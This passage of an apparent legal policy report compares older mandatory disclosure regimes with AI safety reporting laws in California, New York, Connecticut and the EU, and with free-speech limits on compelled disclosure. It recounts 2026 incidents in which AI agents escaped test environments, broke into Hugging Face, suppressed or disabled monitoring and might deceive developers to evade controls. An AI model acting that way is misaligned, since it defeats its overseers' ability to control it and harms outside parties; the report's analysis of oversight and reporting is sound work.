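An agency can also loosen an order as easily as it issued it. NHTSA originally gave companies one day to report serious crashes. In 2025 it extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some crashes involving driver assistance, including those in which a car merely had to be towed.

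The most instructive test of the order was the Cruise crash that also led to the investor suit against GM. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and accept closer supervision. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Unlike the investors, NHTSA didn't need to show that anyone had relied on the reports or lost money, because leaving out the dragging was itself the violation.

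Two million dollars is trivial for a company that had cost GM billions. The case mainly shows that a filing duty makes an omission easy to prove.

The crash data also depend on how well each manufacturer monitors its cars. Companies whose cars transmit data learn of crashes that other companies miss, so they report more. NHTSA warns against using the figures to compare companies.

### Medicines

For three decades American drug law mainly regulated labels. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act banned misbranding, and a 1912 amendment banned false claims of a cure if the seller intended to defraud. Neither required safety testing before sale. The limits of deception law became clear in 1937, when a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called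 it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, it also required proof that a drug works and gave the FDA power to demand reports of experience with drugs already on the market. Companies have faced criminal charges for withholding such reports. In 1985 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to failing to tell the FDA about deaths linked to the arthritis drug Oraflex and was fined $25,000.

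Manufacturers can report only the reactions they hear about, mostly from doctors and patients, who usually have no duty to tell anyone. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 60 reports of liver failure would suggest about 1,000 cases. The FDA's database can therefore show that a reaction happens, which is often the important thing, but not how frequently.

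The duty to publish trial results grew out of a fraud case. GlaxoSmithKline had run at least five studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents and published only one. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for fraud, alleging that it had hidden evidence that the drug didn't work in young people and might increase suicidal thinking. The company settled within three months, paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. General fraud law succeeded quickly here, but the settlement bound only one company. In 2007 Congress required sponsors generally to post results from most trials of approved drugs and devices, and a later rule extended the duty to many unapproved products.

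Compliance with the trial reporting rules has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals. A 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general found late or missing results for 37 of the 72 trials it examined, all funded by the National Institutes of Health.

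The most likely reason is weak enforcement. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, but the daily fines start only if a sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days. The FDA didn't send its first such notice until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. The company that received it soon posted its results.

### Mines

Congress required mine operators to disclose safety records that were already public. Federal inspectors visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration posts the violations online. Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by the publicly traded company Massey Energy, received more than 500 citations and orders in 2009, while Massey was telling investors that it took safety seriously. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

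After the explosion, investors sued Massey for fraud over its statements about safety. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. Prosecutors had less success with the chief executive, Don Blankenship. A jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of lying to regulators and investors. The settlement money went to shareholders, and neither case helped the miners.

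Three months after the explosion, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, to require listed mine owners to include their safety records in their SEC filings. Most of this information was already public, so the change made it possible to test whether it matters where a company publishes it. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, citations at the affected mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, but output per worker also fell by about 0.9%.

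Listed companies may instead have become more careful after watching what happened to Massey. Mines also report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain part of that decline, although citations issued by government inspectors fell as well. If the effect is real, executives and investors respond to safety figures that were already public, perhaps because someone at the company now has to sign them. That is encouraging for AI disclosure, but the mine figures were meaningful because they drew on government inspections, and no government inspector visits AI laboratories to count violations.

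### Cyber incidents

Before 2022, data breach and securities laws led to some reports of hacking, but companies that ran vital infrastructure often had no federal duty to tell the agencies that defend against such attacks. In May 2021, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy*, CISA's acting director told a Senate committee that the company had not immediately notified the agency or shared technical details, which might have helped CISA protect others.

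The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act followed in March 2022. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it gives a company 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when the company "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The report must describe the affected systems, the dates, the weaknesses the attackers used and whatever the company knows about the attackers' identities, and the company must update it as facts emerge. Congress barred CISA from demanding the first report sooner, so that victims have some time to deal with the attack.

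The act protects companies that report. CISA must remove the victim's identity before sharing a report with the public, and the report is exempt from freedom of information requests. Under the U.S. Code, neither the report nor drafts written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court. Regulators generally can't use a report to punish the company that filed it. A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it what happened and, after 72 hours, issue a subpoena, and the U.S. Code lets CISA pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators. The act sets no fine for failing to report, but a company that defies the subpoena risks contempt of court.

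More than four and a half years later, no company has had to file a report, because the duties begin only with CISA's final rule. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). A lapse in the department's funding delayed public meetings on the rule from the spring until June, when more than 1,200 people took part. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

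Much of the delay concerns scope. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and industry objected to the cost and the overlap with other rules. An AI law covering a handful of developers should be easier to finish. But CIRCIA also depended on agency rulemaking, so passing a statute may not avoid the delays of that process.

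The act would also have done little about the incidents of 2026. Like the SEC's cybersecurity item, it places the duty to report on the victim, the organization that "experiences" an incident, which in July was Hugging Face. OpenAI's six weeks of escapes before that would probably not have counted, since a reportable incident must involve something like a substantial loss of data or a disruption of operations.

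### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

Airlines already had to report accidents and some serious incidents. But only the crew might know about a near miss caused by a misunderstanding, and pilots who reported one could lose their licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

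Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before adding a report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports against the people who filed them. It also waives the fine or suspension for someone it catches by other means, provided that:

- the violation was neither deliberate nor a crime, and didn't lead to an accident;
- the person had committed no other violation in the past five years;
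- the report went to NASA within ten days.

A pilot who thinks he may have broken a rule therefore has a strong reason to file a report. The system now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has collected more than two million.

Aviation is the only one of the six industries with a program built around near misses. To encourage reports, the program keeps individuals' identities out of public view and waives some punishment. The reports can't be used to calculate accident rates, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 85 occasions since late 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner there had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had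 not moved the helicopter route.

### Features that recur

In all of these systems, the trigger is an event or date that a compliance officer can recognize, such as a claim, a crash, a death, or the end of a trial, so nobody has to determine whether the company misled someone. The "substantial" cyber incident comes closest to an exception, and industry fought over that definition longest.

The general law stayed in force alongside the new disclosure duty and usually became easier to use. GM and Cruise, for example, were charged with misleading a regulator they were required to inform. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect something similar for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They think existing agencies could act on much of the information from an adverse event reporting system, perhaps without new AI-specific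 authority, and that the reports would also show where new authority was needed.

Whether a report is confidential depends on its purpose. Congress made reports public when it wanted investors or doctors to change their behavior, but promised secrecy and some protection from punishment when it wanted victims to admit something embarrassing. A single AI report could hardly serve both purposes well.

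Enforcement matters more than the size of the penalty a statute allows. Most drug trial sponsors missed their deadlines for reporting results while the FDA did not impose the heavy fines available to it.

This comparison is biased toward finding the older law inadequate, because it covers industries in which a disaster led to a new law. Legislatures don't pass such statutes for industries where fraud law and liability work well enough, and nobody writes about those industries as examples.

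### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw lessons for AI from nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and argue that good safety records would lower a responsible developer's legal risk. They acknowledge that commentators disagree about how closely AI should follow other dangerous industries.

Road deaths can be divided by miles driven and mining injuries by hours worked, but AI has no settled unit for calculating incident rates. Suppose developer A runs 10 million agent sessions, checks 100,000 of them at random and finds 10 escapes. Developer B runs 1 million sessions, checks them all and finds 20. B has reported twice as many escapes as A, and 20 times as many per session run. But A found 100 escapes per million sessions checked, and B found 20, so A's agents are probably escaping five times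 as often. Even that comparison assumes that the two companies define sessions and escapes the same way, and that their agents were doing equally risky work.

The developer may also be the only one with evidence of an incident. Police record car crashes, doctors see drugs' side effects, and insurers see tire failures, so outsiders can notice when a company's filings are incomplete. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and does nothing visible, the only trace may be in the developer's own logs, so a false or missing report would be very hard to detect without an audit or a whistleblower.

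The small number of AI companies also makes anonymity harder. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among tens of thousands of others, but the country has only about six frontier developers, so an anonymous account of a model escaping during training would probably identify its source to anyone in the business. Aviation's protections might work better for individual engineers than for companies, since an engineer who reported a mistake could remain anonymous among hundreds of colleagues.

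Disclosure rules can cover a product before it is sold, as they do for new drugs. This matters for AI because, as Kierans and colleagues warn, developers may use their most capable models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. Carmakers mostly report on products they have already sold, but a company testing a new drug on people has to tell the FDA within seven days of learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The FDA can require this because no such trial may begin without its permission. An AI developer doesn't need permission to start a test, so a statute that copied the seven-day rule would also have to define which tests it covers.

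## AI disclosure statutes already enacted

California, New York and Connecticut have passed safety reporting laws for the largest AI developers, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same companies. California's law and the AI Act were already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incidents of 2026 have tested both.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Connecticut SB 5 | EU AI Act |
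|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | October 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same | Presumed to apply above 10^25 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The company's own officers and directors | The European Commission's AI Office |
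| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Quarterly | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1,000 per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher |

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no sales could therefore train an extremely capable model and avoid most of the law.

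The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

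A large developer has four continuing duties:

- *Framework.* It must publish and follow a document on how it identifies dangerous capabilities, secures its models and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the models it uses internally, including the risk that one gets around its oversight. The company has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
- *Transparency report.* When it releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
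- *Internal-use summaries.* Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
- *Employee reports.* It must let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and pass those concerns to its officers and directors every quarter.

The internal-use summaries matter because a developer may run its most capable model in its own laboratory for months, and the transparency report is due only when outsiders get access. But the law doesn't prescribe any tests. A developer summarizes whatever assessments it has made, so it can report less by testing less, as long as it still follows its own framework. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although it must explain the redactions and keep the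 full text for five years.

The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Its labor provisions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bar a developer from punishing them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

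### What counts as a critical safety incident

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
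2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

The outside harm case, in which escaped agents damage another firm's systems, mostly falls outside this list. Nobody is injured, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized, which on the most natural reading happens only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A developer whose agents destroyed $900 million of another firm's data would then have nothing to report. A court could read "harm" more loosely, to include smaller damage from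 an event that might have become a catastrophe, but the narrow reading seems to have prevailed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

The silent near miss has a better chance of qualifying, because the fourth kind of incident requires deception but not harm. An agent that finds and uses an open internet connection deceives nobody, and Anthropic's intrusions began that way. But an agent that hides its messages or disguises its traffic probably does deceive its developer.

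The exception for tests covers only those meant to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so if its agents deceived the company to escape, the exception arguably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could answer that by lowering safeguards for the test, it was inviting every kind of deception.

The condition about catastrophic risk gives the developer the most discretion. The developer itself decides whether an escape materially raised the risk. If it decides the answer is no, it files nothing, so the state has no record of the decision to review.

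One episode from 2026 comes close to the fourth kind. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's early October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the remaining question would be how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because the statute exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary of them each year.

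The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 would cover much more, because its definition of "control incident" requires neither deception nor damage. California could adopt such a standard without new legislation. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate California law. But developers would have little reason to choose a stricter rule.

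### Statements that developers must make

SB 53's framework requirement may do more about the silent near miss than its incident reports do. *Macquarie* protects a company that has made no statement, but a large frontier developer subject to SB 53 must publish a framework describing how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. An escape may then show that the description was misleading or that the company wasn't following it. Either would violate the law, so the silent near miss becomes similar to the contradicted assurance.

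California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The state doesn't have to show that anyone bought a share or a product. A developer has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose executives sincerely believed a careless assurance could therefore still be liable, whereas under Rule 10b-5 it would probably escape liability for lack of scienter.

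The ban covers a promise that models are "securely contained" only if containment bears on the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer would argue that a harmless escape had nothing to do with mass casualties. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

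The developer also writes the safety framework that the state holds it to. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misaligned behavior in models with high hacking ability, and the group said the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release.

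Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and it has apparently never announced a result. If a developer can defend itself by citing its own unclear drafting, developers benefit from writing vague frameworks, much as companies benefit from puffery under securities law.

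### How California has enforced its law

California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. This supports the view that general law is enough, since the state was able to sue over the Hugging Face intrusion without its new statute.

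California already had an office for receiving incident reports, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still had to investigate to find out what had happened. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena seeking more information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. According to his office's account in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. Under a broader definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report each such case within 15 days of discovering it. In September Bonta also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging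 Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately.

OpenAI fought SB 53 before it passed and now wants California to strengthen it, according to a headline in The Next Web. The law's yearly review concerns which models and developers the law covers, so changing the definition of an incident would require new legislation.

### New York and Connecticut

New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and the governor and legislators then agreed to amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds, framework, transparency report, ban on misleading statements and all four kinds of critical safety incident. It would therefore treat the three test cases much as California does, but differs in the details of enforcement.

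New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define that word. A company whose staff have seen the evidence but whose leaders haven't understood it would find it harder to argue under New York's wording that the reporting period hasn't started.

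The difference in deadlines could matter in a case like OpenAI's. On July 5 the company opened a security incident over its agents' behavior. Suppose that both laws had been in force, that the behavior qualified as a reportable incident under both, and that OpenAI already knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Its report to New York would have been due by July 8, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its report to California would have been due by July 20, a week after the break-in ended. If the staff who saw the problem in late May had known enough, both reports would have been due by mid-June.

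New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system, at large developers' expense. That should reduce the risk that reports go unread, as many did at the road safety agency NHTSA. Large developers must register with the office and name a contact person. The penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries, while New York requires the office to agree to it.

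The most important difference is that New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could presumably use this power to require notice of harmless escapes. A developer might argue that the office can't use a rule to get around the legislature's definition of an incident, but the power expressly covers "additional" reporting, which gives the office a much clearer basis than the FTC or the SEC has. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions comparable to California's (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

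Connecticut requires much less. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, protects employees from retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process by January 1, 2027. A company must share each report with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any who are accused in it. The company has no duty to tell the state or publish anything.

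If a developer kept quiet about a near miss, Connecticut's SB 5 would have an effect only if an employee responsible for catastrophic risks chose to report it. The employee would need a good-faith belief that the company's activity posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk omits evasion of the developer's control, which California and New York include, so a model's escape would count only if it raised the danger of something else on the list, such as a cyberattack. The same conditions would apply to harm outside the company. SB 5's frontier provisions don't ban false safety statements, so a contradicted safety assurance would fall under the state's ordinary consumer law.

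### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to the Commission, developers must also notify it when they know they are developing such a model, so it learns of the model before release.

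The EU's definition of a serious incident fits the outside harm case better than California's. It covers an AI malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The law sets no billion-dollar minimum. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the reporting deadlines. After learning of their model's involvement, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for serious harm to property.

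The silent near miss would usually not qualify, because it caused no harm. The AI Act also has no general ban on misleading the public like California's, so a contradicted assurance would fall mainly under European consumer law. A developer can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information.

It is disputed whether these duties apply during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the summer's incidents. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is in testing, but it will if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging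 Face.

On that view, the act covers the outside harm case but not the silent near miss. A developer could object that an escape doesn't put a model on the market, since nobody has offered it to customers. That argument is reasonable for the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, the argument would depend on whether OpenAI was already selling the model in Europe when the agents escaped.

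The AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but later that month it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of questions went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and a second set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

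By mid-October, the European Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's intrusions. It judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, Euronews reported, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later gave a slightly different chronology. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had answered a general request and specific questions about the incidents had followed on November 6. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

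Virkkunen also said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Part of the reason, she said, is that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is the best evidence so far of how a mandatory system performs on these incidents. The duty led to reports, but the reports couldn't include information that the developers hadn't collected, and the regulator still needed its power to ask questions.

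The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The sources suggested the Commission could get around the testing exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would amount to about $68 billion over a year, so a 3% fine would be roughly $2 billion.

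### Mandatory reports as evidence of fraud

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that their duties add to those under other laws, so complying with them is no defense against a charge of fraud. Companies' filings under these statutes may make fraud easier to prove, as Pao and colleagues at the law firm Cooley warned companies in June 2026.

Pao and colleagues describe two ways a company's public statements can diverge from its filings. A chief executive might tell investors that the company has strong incident reporting across "all" its AI systems when its filing describes a process for only one family of models. Or a company might use a technical term loosely in public after a statute or industry standard has given it a precise meaning. They advise companies to use the same vocabulary everywhere, check their statements for words like "every" and "fully", and prefer plain, nontechnical language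 in public. If companies follow the last recommendation, their public statements may get vaguer as their filings get more precise.

A report also establishes when a company knew something. Suppose a developer tells New York on March 3 that an agent has deceived its monitors and escaped, and on March 10 the developer's chief executive assures investors that every model is securely contained. The report shows that the assurance was false and that somebody at the company knew of the escape a week earlier. The report couldn't itself be the fraud, because it isn't a statement to investors, but it would provide much of the proof.

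Anyone can see the proof in a published framework or transparency report, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential in both states. Private investors generally can't demand the confidential documents until their suit has survived a motion to dismiss, and without them it may not survive. Government lawyers have better access. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services are allowed to share incident reports with state agencies and the federal government, which presumably includes the SEC and the FTC. Congress barred the use of cyberattack reports as evidence against the victims who filed them, but neither state gives AI developers that protection. This makes the reports more useful to prosecutors, but it also gives developers a reason to read "critical safety incident" narrowly and write as little as possible.

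The internal reports required by California and Connecticut help show what executives knew, which is the hardest element of securities fraud to prove. Connecticut's statute requires the company to share each report and each update on the resulting investigation with officers and directors, which is stricter than the quarterly summary Pao and colleagues describe. A director who has received an engineer's warning about an escape can't easily claim ignorance of it, whereas OpenAI's leaders could claim ignorance about their agents in early July. But the duty covers only warnings about catastrophic risk that employees choose to write.

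An investor suit could cost a publicly traded developer far more than state penalties. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a $1 million penalty for a materially misleading framework. If the same document misled investors and the share price fell when the truth came out, the company might owe billions of dollars in damages, although the investors would have to prove scienter and the state would not.

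## Free speech limits on compelled disclosure

The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects a right not to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court ruled that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. Companies have the same right, though courts protect it less when the speech is about something they sell.

A developer can therefore raise a free speech objection to almost any duty to publish safety information, whether the duty comes from a new AI statute, an SEC rule or an FTC order, because each makes the company say something it would rather not. The First Amendment doesn't protect commercial deception, so a developer that falsely says its agents are contained has no free speech defense against a fine. But it can raise the objection if the government also tries to make it tell people what happened.

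### The three levels of review

Courts judge compelled disclosures by one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without demanding more than necessary |
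| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the government compels | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws pass |

The core of commercial speech is advertising and other speech that proposes a sale, but courts often include product labels and warnings.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him partly because he hadn't mentioned that losing clients might still owe the costs of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It called an advertiser's interest in withholding such facts "minimal", so the disclosure requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception. The advertisement was a half-truth, because most people don't know that lawyers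 distinguish between fees and costs.

Most courts have since applied *Zauderer* to disclosures with aims other than preventing deception, such as cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) report in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that some judges and companies want to confine it to misleading speech. If courts agreed, a law requiring developers to publish safety information to promote safety would have to pass a stricter test, while an order to correct a false claim would still get the more lenient one.

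The Supreme Court narrowed the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about pregnancy centers that try to dissuade women from having abortions. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, 5–4, that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California also required unlicensed centers to state in their advertisements that they weren't licensed medical facilities. The Court thought this requirement would probably fail even under *Zauderer*, because California showed only hypothetical harm and the notice could drown out the advertiser's own message.

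The justices added that they didn't question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". Supporters of AI disclosure can cite that line, although warnings about AI are new. The intrusions of 2026 should help them more, because the government can now point to actual harm.

*NIFLA* also encouraged companies to argue that a factual warning is controversial if scientists disagree about it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. In 2023 it struck down California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the finding behind it. Unlike the phone notice, which described the undisputed content of federal guidelines, the glyphosate warning made sellers repeat one side's conclusion.

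### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress tried to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbors. It required companies that file with the SEC to check whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products came from the region. A company that couldn't rule this out had to send the SEC a report on its suppliers and post it on its website. The report had to list any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

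The National Association of Manufacturers raised a free speech objection to that phrase, but not to the rest of the report. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2014. Judge A. Raymond Randolph wrote that the phrase made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if its purchases had financed the fighting only indirectly. The panel reconsidered after the full court held, in the case about meat labels, that *Zauderer* isn't limited to preventing deception, but it reached the same result in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). The majority held that *Zauderer* covers advertising and product labels, not a statement in a securities filing or on a company's website. It added that the government was only guessing that the phrase would reduce the violence, and that the phrase was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

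Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought it strange to review a disclosure more strictly when it appears in one yearly report than when it appears on every package.

The rest of the reporting duty stayed in force. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a developer to report that an agent left its test environment on a particular date, but a requirement to state that the model "has not been found to be safe" would be much easier to challenge.

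### Content moderation reports

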